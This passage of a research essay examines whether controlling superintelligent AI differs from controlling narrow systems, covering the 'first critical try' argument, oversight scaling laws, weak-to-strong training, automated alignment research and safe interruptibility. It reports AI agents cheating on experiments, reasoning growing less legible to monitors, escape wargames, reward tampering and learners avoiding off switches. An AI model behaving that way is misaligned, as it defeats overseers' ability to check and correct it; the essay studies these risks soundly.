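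He accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but argues that they cannot learn from a catastrophic mistake with a stronger one, because nobody will be left to correct it. The first try that can kill everyone, the "first critical try", has to succeed, even if there are many tries before it.

A team of narrow AI systems can also do irreversible harm. If the programs that control a dam opened all its gates at once, they could drown people in a nearby town. But the engineers would survive and could build the next dam differently. Yudkowsky fears a failure that also ends people's ability to learn from it.

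Even that kind of failure doesn't require superintelligence. Suppose a country built a network of radars and simple programs that launched nuclear missiles whenever it detected an attack. One false alarm could destroy much of civilisation, so its designers would also face a critical try. They could at least prepare by testing the network on thousands of recorded flights, storms and flocks of birds. These tests would be informative because a radar behaves the same way whether or not the missiles are armed.

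Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. Their example is space probes, which nobody can bring back for repair. They credit such successes to good tools and strong predictive theories, and think AI researchers have neither. Irreversibility is therefore much more serious when combined with the other premises. The table shows how far each premise applies to a few systems.

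| System | Overseers can't judge its work | Takes overseers into account | Finds unlisted options | Failure could be irreversible for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fleet of warehouse robots | No | No | Rarely, and by accident | No |
| Automatic missile network | Mostly no | No | Rarely, and by accident | Yes |
| Team of language-model agents in 2026 | Sometimes | To some extent | Yes | Not so far |
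| Hypothetical superintelligence | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |

The language-model teams are the hardest to classify because they already share some features with the hypothetical superintelligence, but people can still recover from their failures.

### How much "before" reveals about "after"

Even if all four premises are true, a method that works before the gap might also work after it, so the argument needs reasons to expect that it won't.

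One argument is that an AI that can't take over has a reason to cooperate that disappears once it can. Carlsmith makes this argument, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who illustrate it with a colleague named Bob, whom someone wants to make dictator of a country. To see whether Bob would abuse power, that person could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behaviour there reveals little about how he'd behave with an army.

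Researchers could test a weaker AI by trying to trick it into believing that it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for fake weapons differs from one that has built real weapons and understands them in detail. Using tests of the first AI to predict how the second will behave requires a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could test that theory in advance.

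Yudkowsky adds that some problems may not exist yet in weaker systems. One example is an AI deliberately deceiving its developers. With no other information, he guesses that deception appears about midway among the problems of superintelligence, which would mean that around half of them appear only after it does. The guess isn't based on data, but it shows why a list of known problems may be incomplete.

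His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception once they became intelligent enough. He takes this as evidence that a rapid gain in capability can break many earlier safeguards at once. But this is only one case, and AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their systems and revise their methods when something begins to go wrong.

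The supplement also compares AI safety with Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would fail for a package sent to a distant star at close to the speed of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. However, the same theory generalised extremely well, from falling objects on Earth to the motions of planets. A commenter on a review of the book makes a similar point, that a machine built in America usually still works when it is taken to Australia. Conditions "after" will certainly be different, but the argument has to show that the differences will affect whatever makes a control method work.

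Controlling superintelligent AI is probably a different problem because the AI's chance of winning against humans changes what it has to gain by misbehaving. This is a good reason to distrust methods that rely on threats, rewards or observed good behaviour, but a weaker reason to distrust a method that reliably gives an AI good goals, if anybody finds one.

### Could developers correct mistakes along the way?

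The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's view is too "binary". In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he points out that AI's capabilities have so far grown quickly but continuously. AI also passes the human level at different times for different skills, so he expects no single moment when it becomes superhuman.

In cybersecurity, for example, he expects AI to match a top expert of 2025 first, then a top hacking team, and only later the best national agencies. At each stage, people would see what went wrong and could improve their methods, while using AI for defence and research. A badly aligned model would probably cause smaller accidents long before it could kill everyone.

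Barak thinks things could still go badly, because people might explain the accidents away or fail to solve the underlying problem in time. But he thinks they would then have "had many shots and missed them all" rather than missed their only one.

One commenter replied that gradual progress does not remove the gap between situations where people can observe their failures and learn from them and situations where "failure kills the observer". However slowly developers cross that gap, they still have to rely on methods that nobody has tested in the second kind of situation.

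Another commenter makes the disagreement more exact by defining two levels of capability. Above $X$, a misaligned AI can reliably hide its aims, and at $Y$, AIs together could take over. Researchers can catch and study misaligned systems only below $X$, but their methods have to work up to $Y$.

If $Y$ is no higher than $X$, Barak's hopes are reasonable, because researchers can study misaligned systems up to the dangerous level. If $Y$ is much higher, developers will pass through a long stretch in which every misaligned system looks well behaved. Slower progress would give them more time in that stretch to invent other methods, such as better ways to examine a model's internal workings, but it would not by itself produce visible failures to learn from.

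The example also assumes that misaligned models would cooperate, each waiting for a stronger successor to take over. Barak finds this unlikely. A model that did not expect its successors to share its goals might act early, even with poor odds, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. Gradual correction therefore depends partly on whether AI systems would cooperate against people.

The attack on Hugging Face partly fits Barak's expectations, because people noticed the failure, survived it and studied it. According to Platformer, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated it over six days and published a 91-page report. But OpenAI didn't have to reveal so much, and people cannot correct failures that companies keep secret. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter version of the AI would have tried to cover its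 tracks. One detected attack can't settle this, because it doesn't show how many attacks people missed.

Barak asked what evidence from current systems would change his critics' expectations. One commenter would take the optimists' case more seriously, without necessarily accepting it, if models scored close to zero on tests for misconduct that they are already capable of avoiding, such as lying in their written reasoning or deleting a company's code. The same would be true if humans fully understood GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny language model. Another warned that falling failure rates can look like progress even when the underlying problem remains.

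The speed of progress matters to both sides. In the discussion of *The Problem*, which argues that the danger is extreme, a commenter judged that three years of work with AI near the human level would make a takeover look about three times less likely. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* is more pessimistic, arguing that developers may lose control before they can fix their mistakes, and that even an easy solution won't help a company that skips it to beat a competitor. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* falls in between, sympathizing with the book's thesis only if the thesis is limited to techniques like today's.

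### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence needs a separate theory of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without becoming anything like a separate species. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they also consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent.

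Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. They argue that a system's safety depends on how much power people allow it, and that people can limit this power however intelligent the system is. In their view, control requires a large amount of ordinary work rather than one solution that must be found before a deadline. In presentation slides, Narayanan predicts that most tasks in the future will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

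The chess engine is a good example for people who favor controlling AI systems by limiting what they can affect, since its operator controls it entirely this way. This approach also explains why a mediocre program that runs a dam needs stricter supervision than a brilliant one that plays chess. Operators can use it now, because they can check a system's permissions far more easily than its motives.

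A system can use its intelligence to gain power, for instance by persuading people to do what it has no permission to do itself. Yudkowsky thinks a system much smarter than people could probably gain power just by producing text for them to read. Nobody has tested this, and people do resist persuasion, particularly when several must approve a decision. Still, the limits on a chess engine are reliable because the engine never works against them, and a superintelligence might.

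Owners also have reasons to relax the limits. An assistant that can send emails and spend money is more useful than one that can only make suggestions. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach needs institutions that keep the limits in place anyway. Yudkowsky also objects that a system too weak to be dangerous could not stop other people from building a dangerous one.

The two sides also disagree about recovery. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer making society more resilient over drastically restricting AI. Resilience helps people withstand and recover from harm, which makes it a sensible response to most cyberattacks. It cannot help after a failure that leaves nobody to recover, so their argument depends on such failures being very unlikely.

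In her reply to "AI as Normal Technology", oliviahelens argues that the paper moves too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is a normal technology. Electricity also spread gradually, but unlike a power station, a superintelligent AI might have a reason to mislead the people who run it. Slow adoption would give people more time to develop better methods of control, but it does not show that their current methods will be enough.

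### Is containment mathematically impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers what looks like a much stronger argument. It uses computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, to prove that no algorithm can contain every possible superintelligence.

They represent the system as a program $R$ that receives information $D$ about the state of the world. A containment algorithm needs two functions. The function $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ decides whether running $R$ on $D$ would harm humans, and $\text{Control}(R, D)$ blocks the program if it would and lets it run otherwise.

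The proof relies on a result that Alan Turing established in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no program can always tell which. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

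1. Suppose that a perfect $\text{Harm}$ function exists, which gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Build a new program, $\text{HaltHarm}(T, I)$, which first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If $T$ finishes, the new program carries out $\text{HarmHumans}()$, an action that is certain to harm people.
3. $\text{HaltHarm}(T, I)$ therefore harms people if and only if $T$ finishes.
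4. Applying $\text{Harm}$ to $\text{HaltHarm}(T, I)$ would then reveal whether $T$ finishes. As this works for every $T$ and $I$, it would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable.
5. So no perfect $\text{Harm}$ function exists.

They then assume that a superintelligence can run any program and has at least one way to harm people. Containing it would require a perfect $\text{Harm}$ function, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

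The proof is valid, but it establishes far less than that title claims. Nothing in the proof depends on intelligence. Suppose a warehouse cart runs a short program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and drives the cart into another one if it finds one. Nobody can tell whether the program is dangerous without settling the conjecture. The theorem applies to every freely programmable machine with enough memory, including narrow ones, so it can't show that controlling superintelligence is a different problem.

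Engineers control carts anyway, because they don't need to judge every conceivable program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to verify, and engineers have verified much more complicated software, including an operating system.

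Alfonseca and colleagues themselves discuss a puzzle that illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, out of all the very simple machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved. Three years later, an online collaboration resolved all the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is still unsolvable.

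The theorem also concerns perfect containment, which Alfonseca and colleagues define as stopping every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. An operator could instead run only programs that come with a proof of safety. If the proofs were sound and defined harm correctly, this would block every harmful program, but also many harmless ones. Supervisors for warehouse carts involve the same compromise, since they sometimes stop a cart that would have caused no accident.

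Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible but doubt that restricted designs would be useful for superintelligence. They argue that a system needs a fully general programming language and information about the whole world to help with epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

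Developers may not even have to give up that generality. Step 2 of the proof works only if the program can carry out $\text{HarmHumans}()$ after $T$ finishes. A calculator that could run any program but was connected only to a small screen could not send an email. An engineer could prove this from the wiring without predicting what the program would do.

With a superintelligence, however, even text on a screen may be dangerous. An engineer can prove that the system outputs only text, but cannot rule out that some text would lead a reader to do something disastrous. That would require knowing every way words can influence people. CSER likewise warns that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice even though predicting it is mathematically possible in principle.

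## Whether control methods keep working as systems get stronger

Nobody can test a control method on a superintelligence yet, but researchers can test it on increasingly capable systems and see whether it starts to fail. If it kept working over a wide range of capability, the step to superintelligence would be less worrying. A method that already struggles with today's systems is unlikely to work on stronger ones.

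The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed scalability as a standard for the field. In the essay that became Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he describes control as narrowing the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other ends. A scalable method should keep working as systems improve, and preferably work better, without new insights. Adapting the method may take some effort, and Christiano would be happy with one that made future systems 1% harder to deploy.

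### Scaling to handle what?

AI can improve in different ways, so Christiano asks what kind of progress a control method is supposed to handle. The supervisor that keeps two carts out of a corridor would still work if the carts got much better at planning routes, because they couldn't get through a closed gate, but it would fail if they learned to open the gate. Calling the supervisor "scalable" therefore means little unless we specify which of these improvements we expect.

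Christiano starts with progress that is easy to foresee, such as faster computers and better optimisation methods. For systems that learn from rewards, he suggests imagining the extreme case, a system that always chooses the output that earns the highest reward. A control method that would fail in that case depends on the system's limitations.

He wasn't predicting this, and guessed that AI would turn out to be controllable even if nobody did special work on the problem. But people working on control can't rely on that guess, just as an engineer designing safety features for a future car can't skip the work by assuming the finished car will have good ones.

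Suppose a user controls a learning system with a button that gives it a reward. The user asks for something and presses the button if the system succeeds, and the system gradually learns to do what the user wants. Christiano finds two things that go wrong as the system improves:

- The user stops being a good judge. If the system plans parties better than any human, the user can only reward plans that look good, so the system learns to make plans look good, whether or not the parties would be.
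- The system may find other ways to get the button pressed. It has learned to pursue the reward and not the user's satisfaction, so it might deceive or threaten the user.

The same system would become much better at protecting itself, because it needs to survive to collect future rewards and nobody has to judge how well it protects itself. This would widen the gap that control is meant to reduce.

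Systems trained to imitate people become less competitive as AI improves, but not more dangerous. An engineer could build a self-driving car by recording an expert's driving and training a model to predict what the expert would do next. The expert takes a few tenths of a second to react to brake lights ahead, so the model learns to wait as long. At 30 metres per second, the car travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. Better learning can't remove the delay, since a perfect copy would include it. The car therefore falls behind cars whose makers specify a goal, such as arriving quickly without a crash, and let the system work out how to drive. Competition would then push makers towards systems that pursue goals, which are harder to control.

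When Christiano wrote the essay, he thought no learning system was capable enough to make the button worth building. Companies now combine the two methods to make chatbots. They first train a model to predict human text, and then people, or models that stand in for people, reward its better answers.

### Two meanings of "prosaic"

Christiano calls AI "prosaic" if people build it with techniques essentially like today's, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. The term covers AI of any strength, so a superintelligence that was just a far larger language model with far more training would be prosaic. Christiano's research is largely about how to control such a system.

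Other writers use "prosaic alignment" for methods that suit only current, fairly weak models, and contrast it with alignment for superintelligence. The two meanings cause confusion over claims such as "prosaic methods won't control a superintelligence". The claim is true by definition in these writers' sense, but in Christiano's sense it is a prediction that experiments on today's systems can provide evidence for or against.

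### How often a weaker overseer wins

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between a "Guard", which stands for the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They score both players with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the Guard has rating $E_G$ and the Houdini has rating $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

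$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal players each win half the time. The Guard wins with probability $1/(1+10) \approx 9\%$ if the Houdini is 400 points ahead, and $1/(1+100) \approx 1\%$ if it is 800 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one contest, and a model can become much more capable in general without becoming much better at, say, hiding a fault in a program. Engels and colleagues therefore also used each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

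"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that skill at a contest depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all. Above it, skill rises linearly until there is nothing left to gain, and then stays flat. The paper tests this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models played better as general ability increased until they found the winning strategy, which is to bring the count to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. After that, more general ability made no difference. Control would be much easier if skill at escaping human oversight had a similar ceiling and overseers could reach the same level.

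The slope of the middle stage determines how much an advantage in general ability changes the chance of winning. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini are evenly matched, then the Houdini gains 400 points of general ability. If each general point adds one point of skill, the Guard wins 9% of the time. If each adds half a point, the gap in skill is 200 points and the Guard wins 24% of the time.

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four contests between language models and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points stronger than the first overseer.

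| Contest | The overseer's task | What happened as models got stronger | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improved, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
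| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improved, escaping AIs hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other methods, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at misleading a judge, presumably because each faced an equally able opponent.

In the code results, stronger models beat the overseer more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. This is less alarming than it looks, because working faults from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

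Wargames has the lowest success rate even though stronger models were hardly any better at escaping, so the AI trying to escape must have had a large advantage from the start. The results may also reflect how a language model tells stories more than how an AI would escape, because another language model narrated the events and decided who had won. In 12% of the games, this narrator introduced the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI tried to manipulate.

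The researchers extrapolated all four percentages from fitted lines to a gap of 400 points, because the 14 models' general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377. The slopes of those lines are probably more useful than the percentages. They suggest that operators should choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system.

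### Checking a strong system in several steps

In nested oversight, people use a trusted system to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger system passes, they trust it to check the next, and so on, so they might not have to oversee the strongest system directly. This works only if every check in the chain succeeds.

The formula that Engels and colleagues derived shows when this helps. Suppose the final system is 800 general points stronger than the first overseer, the chain has $n$ equal steps, and each general point adds one point of skill on both sides. Let $A$ be the overseer's advantage in skill over a system with the same general rating. The probability that every check succeeds is then

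$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(800/n \,-\, A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

| Number of steps | Overseer has an advantage of 400 points | Overseer has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

When the overseer has an advantage of 400 points, dividing the gap into four steps works much better than using one because each check is easier. Eight steps work worse than four because every extra check is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage.

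Even the best chain in the table fails two times out of three. For comparison, Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators want nuclear reactor cores to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Developers who kept building stronger systems would also have to succeed with each new generation. If they had a 90% chance of success each time, their chance of succeeding seven times in a row would be less than half.

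The formula also treats the checks as independent, but successive overseers might share a weakness, and so might the layers of defence around a network of agents.

Later studies of debate disagree about how much it helps a weak judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a weak model can score a stronger model's answers more accurately after seeing a critic's argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that human judges corrected their mistakes, but weaker AI judges did not. Its experiments measured each judge's accuracy before the debate and used the same debater throughout, so any difference had to come from the judges.

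The two results may be compatible, since a judge can score answers more accurately on average without giving up a belief it already holds. If people do learn more from debate than weak models do, experiments that use a weak model in place of a person underestimate how well human overseers would judge. But nested oversight would be less promising, because most of its judges are AI systems.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

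Debate is meant to help overseers make fewer mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI asked whether a strong model could learn the right behaviour from an overseer that still makes mistakes.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, some of which were wrong. If the larger model simply copied the small one, it would repeat the errors. The researchers hoped that the larger model already knew how to do the task from its earlier training, so the labels would only have to show it which task people wanted.

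They measured how much of the gap between teacher and student this recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}.$$

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$.

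With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions, which helped it disagree with its teacher. For chess puzzles, the best method was to train a chain of models of increasing size, much as in nested oversight. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to real alignment training. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

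A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the limits mainly to the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long, because the student then starts to learn the teacher's errors.

In 2026 AI systems began to do this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which two people spent a week improving existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

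The success carried over only partly to other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, while the second-best made programming performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't show that such methods fail on large models, but the 97% result on two small models may not carry over to them.

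Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

### Better automated research, less informative reasoning

In a broader follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, power seeking, flattering users by agreeing with them, and giving in to requests designed to get around safeguards.

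Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and looked at its scores on several tests. A monitor blocked any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. A separate check rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. By Anthropic's figures, their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

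The agents' best methods outperformed proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In the experiment most relevant to scaling, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet's work closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. However, the two models had similar general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The result supports one short step of nested oversight, and a chain leading to superintelligence would need many such steps.

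Automated research can still go wrong if the agents cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery" in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. The monitor that looked for cheating read the agents' chains of thought as well as their actions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its chain of thought, but warns that future models might not.

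In 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less informative to monitors. A model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer, and if developers train it to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to leave out anything that looks unacceptable.

The Anthropic and OpenAI findings concern different models and are too few to establish a trend, but together they are less reassuring than the Anthropic finding alone. As models improve, they can do more of the AI safety research, while people may lose one of their best ways to check whether that research is honest.

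Honest research can mislead people too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines work that looks convincing but contains a systematic error that neither people nor AI agents notice, so developers wrongly believe their next system is safe. The paper sets aside sabotage and cases where researchers fail to find a solution and know it.

Chen and colleagues largely avoided this danger by choosing failures that existing tests already measure. But agents cannot improve a score on a failure that nobody has discovered. Some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and measuring them would take far longer than their half-hour experiments. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

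### What experiments cannot yet show

All these experiments used overseers and systems well below superintelligence. Even a larger experiment of the same kind would differ from controlling a superintelligent system in several ways.

Burns and colleagues needed the correct labels to calculate how much of the gap a student had recovered. If a system solved problems that nobody else could solve, they would have nothing to compare its answers with.

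The strong models, including GPT-4, had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks in question, so a weak teacher only had to bring out an ability that the text already demonstrated. No such text exists for superhuman abilities, so they may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues add that a future model will probably be very good at predicting human errors. It could therefore learn to report what a human overseer would believe more easily than what is true, whereas GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned the particular errors of a small model.

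Experimenters sometimes create a gap by withholding information from the overseer. In the debates that Engels and colleagues staged, the judge could not read the source article that held the answer. The judge could have understood the article if given it, but a person overseeing a superintelligence might not understand the evidence even with access to all of it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore argues that experiments should use gaps in several abilities, including reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge.

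The opponents in these experiments were mostly playing a role, because Engels and colleagues instructed ordinary models to deceive or escape. A model that misbehaves on request may be much less persistent than one that has its own reasons. Researchers can train models to misbehave more seriously, but they cannot rehearse the first critical attempt to control a system that could actually defeat them.

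Arbital notes that some difficulties may depend on how capable a system is in absolute terms, rather than on how far ahead of its overseer it is. A model 400 points ahead of a weak judge may be unable to invent a new way of manipulating people, while a superintelligence with the same lead over its overseer might invent several.

More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and they were similarly cautious. They want more work on ways for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones, but think these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. They consider it a central gap that nobody has verified that the AI overseers are themselves aligned, even though companies increasingly rely on them. They also warn that better oversight could make matters worse if developers used it to build systems that people can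 no longer reliably monitor.

However, a control method may not have to work at every level of capability. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith uses "safety at all scales" to mean the ability to safely build even the most powerful AI possible. He thinks this goal is too strict to pursue now, and sees no reason to assume that the same techniques must work at every level. People could aim to control the weakest superintelligent systems, or even somewhat weaker ones, and then get their help with the next generation.

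This would make the problem much more manageable, but it depends on those systems giving honest advice. Carlsmith accepts that they might try their hardest and still report that they can't find a safe way to go further. Their honesty would then help only if developers were willing to stop.

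## Which mechanisms carry over from narrow teams to superintelligence

Using a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one is only one way to control it. Operators of ordinary machines rely more on valves, passwords, approval forms and off switches. Each of these mechanisms depends on assumptions about the machine, and it carries over to a superintelligence only if those assumptions still hold for a much more capable system.

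### Physical limits and verified interfaces

An actuator is a part that lets a machine act on the world, such as a motor or a valve. A valve that cannot open beyond 50% protects the pipe no matter how clever the program running the pump is. But the limit applies only to that valve, so operators also have to assume that the system has no other way to burst the pipe.

Even a crude search can find routes that nobody considered. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a kind of trial and error modelled on evolution, to design a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. An engineer listing the circuit's inputs would probably not have included an aerial. A superintelligence could look for such routes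 deliberately, or persuade a technician to replace the valve.

An interface is verified if engineers have proved that only certain messages or commands can pass through it. The supervisors and shields that keep carts apart work this way. The proof stays valid however capable the system behind the interface is, as long as the hardware behaves as the engineers assumed. The method's weak point is its assumption that every permitted message is harmless, which is easy to check for a command like "set the pump to 40" but very hard to check for a page of advice.

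Operators can narrow the interface. For example, they could allow a superintelligence to submit only formal proofs of theorems that people have chosen. A simple program would check each proof and report only whether it is valid, so nobody would read anything the system wrote. This would be far safer than a chatbot but far less useful. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same conflict in their proposed agent market as the "leakage problem". The market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let something dangerous out.

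### Rewards, approval and access rights

The algebra behind difference rewards holds at any level of capability, but the team's score has to measure what the operator wants. Suppose the score counts parcels scanned at the exit. A cart that can only drive has to bring a parcel to the scanner to raise the score, while a system with access to the warehouse's computers could exploit the same flawed reward by adding scans to the database.

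Soares and colleagues doubt that adding a penalty for tampering would work on a capable system with the wrong goal, because the system would then have a reason to search for kinds of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil, instead of redesigning the toaster. This is a good argument against relying on penalties to restrain a system that still has a reason to tamper. It is weaker against penalties during training, which might change the system's goal.

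Human approval assumes that the reviewer can judge the request. A pump operator can compare the requested flow with the limit printed on the pipe, but someone reviewing a superintelligence's plan for the economy has no such limit. Approval therefore carries over to superintelligence only for results that people can check.

Operators can also divide access rights, so that each unit can use only what its job requires. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and software ties that role to the programs it may run and the tables it may read. Agents may not learn how the monitoring works. This arrangement assumes that units can't obtain or pool each other's rights. That is a safe assumption for a pump controller, which couldn't use a payroll password even if it had one, but a general model could. To divide rights within a single superintelligence,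 operators would have to split the work among several copies, and this would protect them only if the copies did not cooperate against them.

### Interrupting a system that learns

Operators want an off switch in case everything else fails. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) argues that installing the switch is easier than training a system that doesn't learn to avoid it.

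Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, which the operator never intended. A more capable learner might respond to the same incentive by disabling its off switch.

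Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as it should if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily overrides the learner's actions. Whether the override affects what it learns depends on the learning rule.

They compare two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the robot earns reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, each rule moves its estimate towards a target:

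$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action in $s'$, and Sarsa uses the action the robot takes there.

Suppose driving into the yard earns nothing in itself, the best action in the yard is worth 10, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. On half of the visits, the operator forces the robot to take an action worth 0. Q-learning still values the drive at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Sarsa averages 9 and 0 and values the drive at 4.5, so the robot may learn to avoid the yard. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by having it learn from an action the robot would have chosen itself.

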